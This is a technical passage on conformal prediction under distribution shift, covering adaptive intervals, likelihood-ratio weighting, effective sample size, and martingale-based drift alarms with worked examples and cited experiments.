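"Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction" treats ACI as a special case of quantile tracking in which the "score" is a rank among past scores. Tracking the original scores avoids infinite intervals, because each miss raises the threshold by a finite amount. The paper usually sets η to a tenth of the largest recent score. This is about 0.32 in the doubling example, so the threshold needs roughly five excess misses, or at least 17 steps, to reach 3.29. The drift then doubles the interval width, which is easier to interpret than a mixture of finite and infinite intervals.

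The second part, error integration, adds a correction based on the total excess of misses since the start. The correction grows faster as the excess rises, and it can become infinite. It also becomes less sensitive over time, because the formula multiplies the excess by log(t)/t, where t is the number of steps. An excess of 20 misses has about one-seventh as much weight after 10,000 steps as after 1,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw local coverage start to swing late in one long series while the overall average stayed near its target. They attribute this at least partly to the integrator's long memory and suggest summing errors over a trailing window instead.

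The third part, scorecasting, uses a second model to predict the next threshold. It can widen the intervals before the misses occur, so a predictable deterioration might never appear in coverage, even over a short window. For example, the 80% intervals of the ensemble behind official US forecasts of COVID-19 deaths missed in eight of ten weeks in California during the winter of 2020–21. With conformal PID, whose scorecaster also learned from errors in other states, they missed in three. The adjusted intervals were better for planning, but someone who saw only those would have had much less reason to suspect the ensemble. The scorecaster's correction is still visible if someone records it.

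### Detecting drift in order to recalibrate

The algorithm of Liang and colleagues, DriftOCP, keeps the threshold fixed until it has evidence of a change. It divides time into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 and more predictions, and sets each round's threshold from the scores in the round before. After every label, it examines all the stretches within the current round that end at the present step. For a stretch of length m, it computes

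|hits − (1−α)m| / √m

If any stretch exceeds a cut-off, the algorithm flags drift and restarts with a round of three predictions. It keeps the old threshold for that round, then recalibrates only on data from after the restart. A companion version also retrains the model, using all earlier data for training but only data from after the restart for calibration.

Checking every starting point matters when coverage oscillates, because in a single running total a period of too many hits can cancel a period of too many misses. For monitoring, it matters more that the threshold stays fixed during a round. Misses then accumulate uncorrected, so coverage within the round is again evidence about the data.

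For independent data and scores trained in advance, Liang and colleagues prove that regret over T steps with N abrupt changes grows at most in proportion to √((N+1)T), apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method of this type can do better in the worst case. They also compared DriftOCP with score-scale updates like quantile tracking. In one simulation, the standard deviation of the noise jumped from 0.5 to 2 at step 4,000 and to 3.5 at step 7,000. Score-scale updates with large fixed step sizes adapted quickly but made the threshold fluctuate even in stable periods, while those with small or shrinking step sizes lagged after the jumps. DriftOCP's regret was comparable to that of the best step size chosen in hindsight.

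Its restarts give an operator a dated list of detected changes, which is closer to an alarm than anything ACI produces. However, the cut-off for a restart is very conservative. The simulations used 4, and at that value a fall in coverage from 90% to 59% takes roughly 166 predictions to trigger a restart, or slightly fewer with favourable noise. Coverage that is too high triggers one only after at least 1,600 consecutive hits. The theorem's cut-off is far larger, about 69 for a round starting at step 1,000, and would require almost 5,900 misses in a row. These settings support the regret guarantee, and an operator who wanted prompt warnings would need to choose the cut-off differently.

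### Whether to hide drift from users

There are good reasons to hide some drift. A grid operator needs an interval that contains tomorrow's electricity demand, and gains little from being told that July differs from May. If the intervals remain narrow enough to act on, frequent alarms about seasonal changes would mostly lead staff to ignore them.

ACI treats harmful and benign drift identically, correcting miscoverage without changing the model's error. In the doubling example, the forecasts are worse, and whether an interval twice as wide is still usable depends on the decision it supports. ACI also corrects coverage only on average over time. Widening later intervals for other people doesn't help the 20 or so people whose outcomes fell outside their intervals during the adjustment, and a subgroup can stay under-covered indefinitely if the rest are over-covered.

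These arguments concern different audiences, and an operator can satisfy both with little extra work. Users can receive the adapted intervals while the operator records α_t, the width and the share of infinite sets. The operator can also score a second set of intervals that has a fixed error level and isn't used for decisions. Gibbs and Candès plot such a baseline next to their adaptive methods and treat its coverage as a rough measure of the underlying shift. This baseline requires no labels beyond those ACI already needs. The signal is clearest if the baseline also keeps its original calibration scores, because a baseline that recalibrates on recent data will recover its coverage too. Some newer monitors combine adaptation and alarms in one procedure.

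### Late labels

All of this depends on receiving labels promptly. Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome arrives before the next prediction and leave delayed and batched labels as an open problem.

Delayed labels postpone the correction and also make it overshoot. Suppose labels arrive 300 predictions late in the doubling example, and the operator applies each one as it comes in. For the first 300 predictions after the shift, the intervals miss 41% of the time and α_t does not yet respond to the shift. Once the labels for those predictions start to arrive, α_t reaches zero after about 64 updates, but more than 200 labels from the old, narrow intervals have yet to arrive. They push α_t down to about −0.4. This is far below the proof's limit of −γ, which relied on misses stopping as soon as the interval became infinite. Since each hit raises α_t by only 0.0005, the forecaster would then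 issue more than a thousand infinite intervals in a row.

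## Weighted conformal prediction and what its weights reveal

Adaptive conformal inference needs a steady supply of labels. Weighted conformal prediction, introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019), can restore coverage without new labels if only the inputs have changed. It gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The weights also indicate how far the inputs have moved, so an operator might use them as a drift signal.

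### Weighting the calibration scores

The weight of an input x is its likelihood ratio w(x), which is how much more probable x is under the new distribution than under the calibration distribution. Suppose someone mixes the new example in with the n calibration examples, and a statistician has to guess which one is new. Under exchangeability, each has probability 1/(n+1). After a covariate shift, the joint density of the n+1 examples is the product of their old densities, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of whichever one is new. The product is the same in every case, so the probability that example i is the new one is

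w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_(n+1)))

The new score is therefore a random draw from the n+1 scores with these probabilities, and it is at or below their weighted 1−α quantile with probability at least 1−α. The user doesn't know the new example's true score, so the method assigns that example's weight to a score of infinity.

Suppose the three highest-scoring of the nine photographs in the first example (0.44, 0.62 and 0.90) were taken at night, and the target is 80%. If night photographs then grow from a third of the total to half, each night photograph gets a weight of 1.5 and each daytime one 0.75, so the nine weights add up to 9. A new night photograph adds a weight of 1.5 at infinity. Scores up to 0.62 now have only 71% of the total weight, which is below the target, so the threshold rises to 0.90. If night photographs instead grew to 80% of the total, each would have a weight of 2.4. A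 new one would then have 21% of the total weight, which is more than α (20%), so the threshold would be infinite and the set would contain all four labels.

The guarantee holds exactly, even in small samples, if the likelihood ratio is correct, the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, and every kind of new input was possible under the old distribution. Barber and colleagues' weights, which the user fixes in advance, only limit the coverage lost to drift, whereas correct likelihood ratios remove the loss. But coverage can far exceed the target when a single example carries much of the weight.

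### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Operators rarely know the likelihood ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the odds p/(1−p) estimate the likelihood ratio up to a constant factor, which cancels when the method normalises the weights.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, with five input features. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases without a shift. When they resampled the test inputs to create a covariate shift, coverage dropped to 82.2%. Weighting by the true likelihood ratio of test to training inputs brought it back to 90.8%, and weighting by ratios estimated with either logistic regression or random forests gave 91.0%.

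The random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. This happened in about 2% of cases, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. When a probability is near 1, a small change in it changes the weight a lot. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and a probability of 0.995 gives a weight of 199.

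### What the weights measure

Suppose a diagnostic model for MRI scans has a calibration set of 950 adults and 50 infants, and then moves to a children's hospital where 90.5% of patients are infants. Each infant's weight is 0.905/0.05 = 18.1, and each adult's is 0.095/0.95 = 0.1. The weights add up to 1,000, as they do on average for any correct likelihood ratio, but they are very uneven. The effective sample size summarises this unevenness:

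effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Here it is 1,000,000/16,390, or about 61. The 1,000 calibration scans are worth little more than the 50 infant scans alone.

In the airfoil experiment, coverage varied more between splits with weighting than without. Tibshirani and colleagues then ran the unweighted method on unshifted data, using only as many calibration points as the effective sample size. Coverage varied by almost the same amount as with weighting, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation. It is therefore reasonable to use the effective sample size in the earlier formula for the variance of coverage. The table does this for several possible shares of infants, with a 90% coverage target.

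| Infants among new patients | Weight of each infant | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no shift) | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 25% | 5 | 543 | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 10 | 190 | 2.2 points |
| 90.5% | 18.1 | 61 | 3.8 points |

The largest normalised weight shows how much the threshold depends on a single calibration patient. For a new infant at the children's hospital, each infant in the calibration set has 1.8% of the total weight. The threshold is then roughly the fifth-highest infant score, so one unusual scan could move it noticeably.

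A new patient gets an infinite set when their weight w is above 111, because w/(1,000 + w) then exceeds 0.1. No infant in this example has a weight near that. But if a rare condition grew from 0.1% of patients to 15%, each patient with it would have a weight of 150 and get a prediction set containing every possible diagnosis. The calibration set would probably include only one such patient, too few to support a smaller set.

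The share of infinite sets can also reveal a problem that the effective sample size does not. If the calibration set contains nobody with the condition, none of its weights is large and the effective sample size looks adequate. But the new patients will still get large weights if the classifier identifies them as new, and a large enough weight makes a patient's prediction set infinite.

The estimated weights are somewhat uneven even without a shift. When Tibshirani and colleagues applied the method to unshifted airfoil data, weights from logistic regression gave almost the same results as no weighting, but weights from random forests made coverage and interval length slightly more variable. An operator who wants to use the effective sample size as an alarm could find its normal range by training the same classifier to separate two random halves of the old inputs.

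### Large weights without harm, and harm without large weights

Two simulations in Pournaderi (2026), *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, show that the weights reveal little about harm. Both used 40 input features and 500 calibration points, and shifted the inputs by 2.5 standard deviations. The noise in the outcome was the same for all inputs in one simulation, but in the other it grew along a direction partly aligned with the shift.

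| | Constant noise | Noise grows with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage without weighting | 90.1% | 64.1% |
| Infinite sets with weighting | 38.2% | 37.8% |
| Effective sample size in theory | about 1 | about 1 |

The weights gave the same warning in both cases, although the original intervals were still fine in one and had failed badly in the other. This was expected because the weights depend only on the inputs.

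Pournaderi found a similar mismatch in real records of California house prices with an artificial shift. When the shift followed a random direction, unweighted coverage fell to 82%, and weighting made 7–13% of the sets infinite. When the shift favoured high-income districts, where the model's errors were smaller, unweighted coverage rose to 95.9%, but weighting still made up to 9% of the sets infinite.

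Weights near 1 don't show that coverage holds either. If the lender's applicants stay the same but every outcome reverses, the true likelihood ratio is 1 for everyone and the effective sample size equals the full calibration size, yet coverage is 10%. If the inputs change as well, weighting corrects for the change in inputs but not for the change in how they relate to the label.

The weights are more informative when combined with old labels, because they can then be used to estimate the harm to coverage, which the effective sample size does not measure. Under covariate shift, the coverage of a fixed predictor on the new data equals the average of w over the old data, with w replaced by 0 wherever the prediction set misses the true label. Suppose that, in a separate labelled sample with the same mix of patients as the MRI calibration set, the original prediction sets covered 860 of 950 adults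 and 40 of 50 infants. Coverage in that sample is 90%, but reweighting for the children's hospital gives 81%. This estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, and it is wrong if the relation between scans and diagnoses has also changed.

### Why high-dimensional inputs are difficult

Small shifts in many features can together greatly reduce the effective sample size. If independent, normally distributed features each shift in mean, the effective sample size is on average about n·exp(−S), where n is the number of calibration points and S is the sum of the squared shifts, each measured in standard deviations. With 1,000 calibration points and 40 features that each shift by 0.3 standard deviations, it is about 27. If each shifts by 0.4, it is less than 2. An operator who looked at the features one at a time might not consider either change serious.

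With images or text, the classifier may separate old inputs from new ones perfectly. For example, a classifier that detects the scanner's new logo gives every old image a weight near zero and every new image an enormous one. Every prediction set then becomes infinite, even though the diagnostic model's coverage has not changed. Researchers have measured this kind of collapse in safety classifiers. Weighted test martingales are also vulnerable to it because they rely on the same ratios.

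Uneven weights increase coverage error, and no method of choosing the threshold can fully prevent this. Pournaderi proves that, for a fixed score and any rule that chooses a threshold from the calibration data, there are problems where the typical coverage error is at least a constant times 1/√(effective sample size).

A common workaround is to clip large weights at a maximum. If the children's hospital clips at 10, the method in effect calibrates for a population with 84% infants instead of 90.5%, so coverage can drop by at most 6.5 points. Clipping reduces the number of infinite sets but removes evidence that the new inputs are unfamiliar, so an operator who clips should keep a record of the original weights.

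*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses the weights to select calibration examples instead. The method keeps each example with probability w/b, where b is an upper limit on the weights, so the kept examples are a sample from the new distribution. At the children's hospital, with b = 18.1, it would keep all 50 infants and about five adults. It then chooses a threshold that meets the error limit with high confidence for that calibration set, which is a stricter standard than average coverage. If the user supplies a range for each weight, the method chooses a threshold for the worst case within those ranges.

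Park and colleagues report that their approach stayed within its error limit on nine image shifts. On one of the shifts they illustrate, weighted conformal prediction exceeded the 10% limit, partly because of the stricter standard.

### Regularising with the likelihood ratio

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the ratio for each input. They fit a function h(x) that gives every input its own threshold, by minimising

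average pinball loss of h on old data + λ · [β² · average of h² over old inputs − 2β · average of h over new inputs]

Pinball loss is the standard loss for estimating a quantile, λ sets the strength of the second term, and β is a scaling factor that the method fits along with h. Apart from a constant, the expression in square brackets is the average squared distance between βh and the likelihood ratio. Expanding that square produces a term with the average, over old inputs, of h times the ratio, which equals the average of h over new inputs. The method can therefore pull h towards the ratio without knowing the ratio at any point.

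With unlimited data, the resulting sets reach the target coverage on the new distribution if h's family of functions includes the ratio. If it doesn't, coverage falls short by at most the root-mean-square distance between the ratio and the nearest function in the family. Finite samples add a further error, which shrinks as the data grow.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells that had received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. The images come from 51 laboratory runs with slightly different conditions. The classifier was trained on 37 runs, and each of the other 14 served in turn as the new distribution. The table shows how far coverage was from 90% on average.

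| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio regularisation | 1.56 points |
| Doubly robust method, which also estimates score quantiles | 2.62 points |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.03 points |
| Worst-case method | 5.25 points |
| Split conformal prediction | 5.36 points |

Ordinary weighting removed only about a quarter of the error. Regularisation removed about 70%, with sets of similar size.

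They also predicted violent crime rates in US communities, using a model trained on a random half of 1,994 communities. For each of four racial groups, they divided the other half at the median of the group's share of the population, then calibrated on the communities at or below the median and tested on those above it. Split conformal prediction's coverage was too low in two of the four splits and too high in the other two, while their method's coverage stayed closer to the target. These results are encouraging, but the theory does not explain them, because the calibration and test communities do not overlap on the feature that defines the split and the true likelihood ratio therefore does not exist.

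This method's drawback for monitoring is that it has no explicit weights. An operator who adopts it gets better coverage under covariate shift but cannot compute the effective sample size without also running a separate classifier on the inputs.

### Sketched calibration

Much of the loss in effective sample size from weighting can come from changes unrelated to the label. Pournaderi therefore calculates the likelihood ratio from a compressed version of the input, called a sketch, such as a few selected features or a single direction learned from the training data. Compression never lowers the theoretical effective sample size, and coverage is at least 1 − α minus a quantity called leakage.

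Leakage measures how much the compression changes the relation between the sketch and the label. Removing the scanner's logo causes no leakage. But if a sketch of the MRI data discards all information about age, infants and adults can have the same sketch, and the proportion of each changes at the children's hospital. This turns the covariate shift into a concept shift, which no weighting of the remaining features can correct.

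In the simulation where noise grew with the shift, a sketch along one learned direction kept most of the benefit of weighting and produced far fewer infinite sets. The simulation used 200 runs and a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Average coverage | Infinite sets | Runs with coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 64.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Full weights | 93.1% | 37.8% | 6% |
| Weights clipped at 20 | 89.2% | 0% | 21% |
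| Weights from the sketch | 92.3% | 8.0% | 7% |

The sketch also distinguished the two simulations that the full weights could not tell apart. Its theoretical effective sample size was about 442 out of 500 in the harmless case and 23 in the harmful one. An operator could monitor both sets of weights and treat a shift that appears only in the full weights as less urgent. But the sketch can show only that features relevant to the prediction have moved. If the harmless shift had followed the learned direction, the sketch's effective sample size would also have been small, even though coverage would not have fallen.

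A badly chosen sketch can greatly reduce coverage. When Pournaderi aligned the shift with the features that determine the outcome and used a random two-dimensional sketch, coverage was 61%, compared with about 90% under full weighting. Learned sketches also need enough training data. In a nonlinear simulation with a large shift, a three-direction sketch covered 85.1% of cases after 1,000 training examples and 92.3% after 16,000.

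In that simulation, choosing among nine candidate methods, including several sketches, with 100 labelled examples from the new distribution kept average coverage within two points of the target. Pournaderi points out that an operator with those labels could also recalibrate on them directly. The operator could also use them to check whether coverage had fallen, which makes the weights less necessary as an alarm.

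### Preparing for a worst-case shift

Another approach is to choose in advance how large a shift the prediction sets should withstand. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) defines the size of the shift with two numbers. Every data point may move by up to a distance ε, and a share ρ of the probability may then move anywhere. Setting ρ to zero leaves only the limit on distance, known as an ∞-Wasserstein bound, while setting ε to zero leaves a bound on total variation. Unlike weighting, this approach covers changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and it needs no data from the new distribution.

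They show that a limit of this kind on the data implies a similar limit on the scores. If ε is in the units of the score and the calibration set is large, the 1−α+ρ quantile of the old scores, plus ε, is a safe threshold in the worst case. For the forecaster whose residuals are normal with standard deviation 1, allowing for ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2 raises the half-width of a 90% interval from 1.645 to 1.96 + 0.2 = 2.16. If ρ is 0.1 or more, the interval is infinite.

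The operator fixes these widths before any new data arrive, so wide intervals show only that the operator planned for a large shift. If no shift occurs, the intervals of half-width 2.16 cover about 97% of outcomes instead of 90%. The extra margin can also delay a coverage-based warning, because conditions can get considerably worse before coverage drops below 90%. If the score adapts to the input, changes in average width over time still reflect changes in the inputs.

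## Sequential alarms with proven false-alarm rates

An operator who monitors coverage, set size or likelihood-ratio weights has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Checking after every prediction makes it more likely that random variation will cross that threshold at some point. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong about that often at any single sample size, but the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10% as data accumulated. Sequential tests keep the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the operator checks.

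### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale tests whether the data are still exchangeable. After each true label arrives, the operator ranks that example's score among all the scores so far, including its own, and breaks ties at random. Suppose the operator adds a tenth photograph to the nine in the first example, and its true label scores 0.50. Two of the ten scores are higher, so the p-value is (2 + θ)/10, where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The operator then ranks the eleventh photograph's score among eleven scores.

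Under exchangeability, these p-values are exactly uniform and independent of each other. The independence depends on adding each new score to the comparison set. If the operator ranked every new score against the same 1,000 calibration scores, the peculiarities of that sample would affect all the p-values in the same way, and a bettor could eventually profit from them even without a shift.

The bettor starts with a capital of 1. Before each observation, she chooses a nonnegative function h that integrates to 1 over [0, 1], then multiplies her capital by h(p). If p is uniform, the expected multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair and her capital is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value.

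One possible bet is h(p) = 1.5 − p, which increases her capital when the p-value is below 0.5. If a shift made every p-value 0.2, her capital would grow by a factor of 1.3 at each step and first pass 100 at the 18th observation, reaching about 112.

Ville's inequality gives the meaning of that threshold. Under exchangeability,

P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as her capital reaches c. Her bets were fair, so her expected capital is at most 1. It is also at least c times the probability of reaching c, so that probability is at most 1/c. If there is no shift, an alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off, even if the operator checks it after every observation for years.

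Real p-values vary after a shift, which slows the growth. In the earlier forecasting example, where the noise doubles, p-values based on absolute residuals would average about 0.3. The same bet would then take roughly 30 observations to reach 100, provided the old scores greatly outnumber the new ones.

### The search for better bets

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced these tests in 2003, using bets of the form h(p) = εp^(ε−1) for ε between 0 and 1. Ho applied them to change detection in 2005. Ho and Wechsler (2012), in *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream by Testing Exchangeability*, related the method to Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two known distributions. They used this to estimate the mean delay as roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average logarithm of the multiplier.

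The paper uses ε = 0.92, a cautious bet that gains only when p is below about 0.35. If every p-value were 0.2, the capital would take 102 observations to grow from 1 to 100. In a stream of handwritten digits where the set of digits changed three times, the test detected the changes after delays of 45, 99 and 62 observations and raised one false alarm. According to the paper, the test works well only if the classifier behind the scores is reasonably accurate.

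The plug-in martingale of Fedorova and colleagues (2012) estimates the density of the past p-values and uses that estimate as the bet, h. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) reports Fedorova and colleagues' proof that in the long run this martingale grows at least as fast as one with any fixed bet. But the estimate needs data from after the change before it becomes useful, which is a disadvantage when the aim is a quick alarm.

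Volkhonskiy and colleagues reduced the computation by scoring all examples against one fixed training set, whereas the original method recalculates every old score whenever a new example arrives. In their simulations, this inductive version had almost the same delay in detecting a change as the original, but the choice of bet affected the delay a lot. In one setting, the mean of normally distributed data rose by one standard deviation after 200 observations, and each method had a 5% chance of a false alarm before the change. The martingales in the table scored each observation by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the training set.

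| Betting strategy | Mean delay (observations) |
|---|---|
| Average of all the power bets, fixed in advance | 245 |
| Density of the last 100 p-values | 54 |
| 1.5 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.5 | 31 |
| Density learned in advance from an example of a change | 29 |
| Classical method that knows both distributions | 6 |

The crude third bet did almost as well as the one based on an example. Neither came close to the classical method, but that method requires knowing the distribution after a change, which an operator seldom does.

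*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes the Simple Jumper, which handles changes in either direction. It splits the capital equally between three accounts. One bets on small p-values with 1.5 − p, another on large ones with 0.5 + p, and the third doesn't bet. After each observation, the method pools 1% of the money in every account and shares it out equally. An account that has been losing can therefore recover soon after its bet starts winning.

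A Simple Jumper gains little if the p-values spread out but their average stays at 0.5. If the score were the signed residual, this would happen to the forecaster whose noise doubles, because very high and very low outcomes would both become more common. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) adds bets built from Legendre polynomials. The second-degree bet is 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1), which gains when p-values gather near 0 and 1 if ε is positive, or near 0.5 if ε is negative.

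Hallberg Szabadváry compared the Simple Jumper with a combination of first- and second-degree bets on wine data similar to that used by Vovk and colleagues. The combination reduced the median delay from 86 observations to 83 at a threshold of 100, and from 165 to 141 at a threshold of one million. The gain was very small at the lower threshold, which most operators would use, but it would presumably be larger for a shift that changed only the spread.

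### Why capital shrinks in quiet periods

Fair bets usually lose money over time when gains and losses multiply. A 30% gain followed by a 30% loss leaves 91% of the original capital, and the expected capital stays at its starting value only because of rare, enormous winnings. Dai and Bouguelia (2018), in *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection*, show that the logarithm of the capital tends to fall under exchangeability. They propose adding winnings instead of multiplying them.

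With h(p) = 1.5 − p, a bettor typically loses about 4.4% of her capital per observation when there is no shift. If she starts with 1, she would have around 10⁻¹⁰ left after 500 such observations. If all p-values then became 0.2, she would need about 104 observations to reach 100, instead of the 18 she would have needed from her starting capital.

The CUSUM procedure, which Page proposed for quality control in 1954, avoids this by letting the bettor return to a capital of 1 whenever she has less. Its statistic γ follows the rule

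γ_n = h(p_n) · max(γ_(n−1), 1)

and equals the capital she would have if she had started betting at the best possible moment. With a threshold of 10,000 and p-values of 0.2, the alarm would come within 36 observations however long the quiet period had lasted.

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds a new unit of money before every observation:

ψ_n = h(p_n) · (ψ_(n−1) + 1)

Under exchangeability the bets are fair, so the expected total grows by 1 per observation. The expected total at the alarm then equals the expected number of observations until the alarm. Since the total at the alarm is at least c, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations. CUSUM's statistic is never larger than this total, so the same lower bound holds for CUSUM with threshold c.

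This guarantee is weaker than Ville's, because a false alarm will probably happen eventually and may come well before the average wait. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure on uniform p-values with a threshold of one million. The average wait was 1.125 million observations, but half the false alarms came before 781,000 and a quarter before 320,000. For CUSUM, a threshold of 400,000 kept the chance of a false alarm within a million observations below 1%.

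Since Ville's procedure works best at the start and CUSUM later, Vovk and colleagues suggest running both. In their calculations, CUSUM with a threshold that rises in proportion to the number of observations becomes faster than Ville's procedure after about 900 observations without a shift.

### When to retrain: the wine experiment

Vovk and colleagues tested these alarms on a public dataset of 4,898 white and 1,599 red Portuguese wines, each with a quality rating and chemical measurements. They trained models to predict the ratings of white wines and then switched to red wines. In Hallberg Szabadváry's later version of the experiment, the average error of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) rose from 0.49 rating points on white wines to 0.81 on red.

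The first part of the study divided 3,299 white wines into three groups. Each group was in turn the calibration set for a model trained on the other two. A Simple Jumper martingale then processed the calibration wines, followed by 1,599 test wines. When the test wines were also white, the martingale's capital declined. When they were red, it started rising steeply soon after the switch, and with random forests and signed errors all three martingales reached about 10⁷⁰. An operator who retrained as soon as any of the three passed 100 would have at most a 3% chance of ever retraining unnecessarily.

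The second part measured delays over 1,000 simulations. Each used 1,000 white wines for training, another 1,000 for calibration, and then 1,000 red wines. The table gives the median number of red wines before the alarm. Support vector regression is another standard prediction method.

| Score | Ville, threshold 100 | CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | Shiryaev-Roberts, threshold 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
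| Signed error, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed error, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Signed error, support vector regression | 156 | 156 | 142 |
| Absolute error, random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute error, support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |
| Distance to nearest training wine, no labels | 29 | 29 | 27 |

The three procedures took about equally long because the quiet period lasted only 1,000 observations. A Simple Jumper typically has about 2% of its capital left by then, so Ville's procedure needs that capital to grow by a factor of 5,000 to reach 100, while CUSUM needs growth by a factor of 10,000. After 10,000 quiet observations, Ville's procedure would need a factor of about 10¹⁹, and CUSUM would still need 10,000.

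The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of procedure. Signed errors worked better than absolute ones, probably because the models' errors on red wine tended to have the same sign. With absolute errors from support vector regression, at least a quarter of the runs of the Ville procedure went through all 1,000 red wines without raising an alarm.

Vovk and colleagues point out that the neural network lost the most accuracy on red wine and also produced the fastest-growing martingales. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of models and one abrupt change, and drift in a deployed system may be much more gradual.

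They leave the retraining itself as an open problem but suggest how to choose the data for it. The operator could run a martingale backwards from the most recent examples and stop where it detects a change. The examples after that point in time would probably share the current distribution.

### What a martingale alarm can miss

The fastest score in the wine experiment used no labels. Like set size, such a score can be computed immediately but can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Scores based on prediction errors can detect such a shift, but only once the labels arrive.

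The signal from even a large shift weakens over time, because new examples join the comparison set. Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, simulated 5,000 zeros and ones with 10% ones, followed by 5,000 with 40%. Just after the change, a bettor who knows both rates and when the change occurred can multiply her capital by ten about every 7 observations. By the end, the comparison set contains 25% ones, and a tenfold gain takes about 43 observations.

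Her capital in Vovk's simulation still reached about 10²⁵⁶, and a strategy that lacked her knowledge reached 10¹⁹⁵. An abrupt change after plenty of old data is therefore easy to detect. The loss of signal matters more when the change is weak or gradual, or comes soon after monitoring begins. In one wine run that used absolute errors, the martingale stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines. If the shift happened before monitoring began and the comparison set contains no older data, the new examples are exchangeable with one another, so the capital will not grow.

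The order of examples can also break exchangeability for reasons unrelated to the model. A clinic might see routine appointments every morning and emergencies every evening. Vovk and colleagues recommend adding new examples in shuffled batches, which removes ordering patterns within each batch.

The most serious limitation for an operator is that the method tests exchangeability rather than performance. Error-based scores filter out some harmless changes, since a covariate shift that doesn't affect the errors doesn't affect the p-values either. But a Simple Jumper on absolute errors also bets on large p-values, so it can raise an alarm because the model has improved. Betting only on small p-values would prevent this. Even then, the operator can't set how much deterioration is acceptable, so a drop in coverage from 90% to 89% could eventually trigger the same alarm as a drop to 60%.

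Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrated the problem with a two-class simulation in which the second class made up 25% of the original examples. They compared a slow drift in that share from 10% to 45%, which was harmless by their definition, with one from 50% to 85%, which was harmful. The martingales behaved similarly in both. When the share instead jumped to 75% after 100 original examples, which was also harmful, the martingales detected the shift in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

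The comparison somewhat understates what martingales can detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas used an early betting strategy, a mixture of power bets, with Ville's threshold, and did not try a jumper or CUSUM. A better strategy would probably have detected more of the harmful changes, but it would also have detected more of the harmless ones.

### Tracking the risk directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the model's risk has risen by more than a stated tolerance. Risk here means the average of any bounded loss, such as the error rate or the miscoverage of a prediction set. The operator raises an alarm when

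lower bound on current risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

The upper bound comes from a labelled sample of the original data. The operator updates the lower bound as new labels arrive, so it must be valid at all times simultaneously. When the risk has not risen beyond the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

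One way to construct the lower bound is again by betting. For each possible value of the risk, a bettor wagers that the losses will average more than that value. The operator rules the value out once her capital reaches 40 times its starting amount. If the value were correct, Ville's inequality implies that this would happen with probability at most 2.5%. The lower bound is the smallest value not yet ruled out.

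Suppose the prediction sets missed 10% of 1,000 original cases and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the upper bound from a sample of this size was about 2.5 points above the measured risk. With the same margin here, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on current miscoverage exceeds 17.5%.

If the noise doubles and miscoverage jumps to 41%, even ideal bets would need about 24 labels on average to raise an alarm. If miscoverage rises only to 20%, they would need about 1,800. Miscoverage of 16% exceeds the tolerance, but it would have at most a 2.5% chance of ever triggering the alarm because it is below 17.5%. A larger original sample would narrow the range of excess miscoverage that the alarm is likely to miss.

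A hospital might set the tolerance at 2 percentage points for a diagnostic model and accept slower alarms, because confirming a small increase in risk takes many labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative tolerance, such as a 20% increase over the original risk, or a fixed limit, such as a minimum coverage of 85%.

### Drift and delayed labels

The betting bound assumes that the risk stays constant after monitoring begins. For changing conditions, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another bound that requires only independent observations and applies to the average risk since monitoring began. This average reacts slowly to late changes. If miscoverage were 10% for the first 1,000 cases and 30% from then on, the average would take another 600 cases to reach 17.5%, and the lower bound would take longer.

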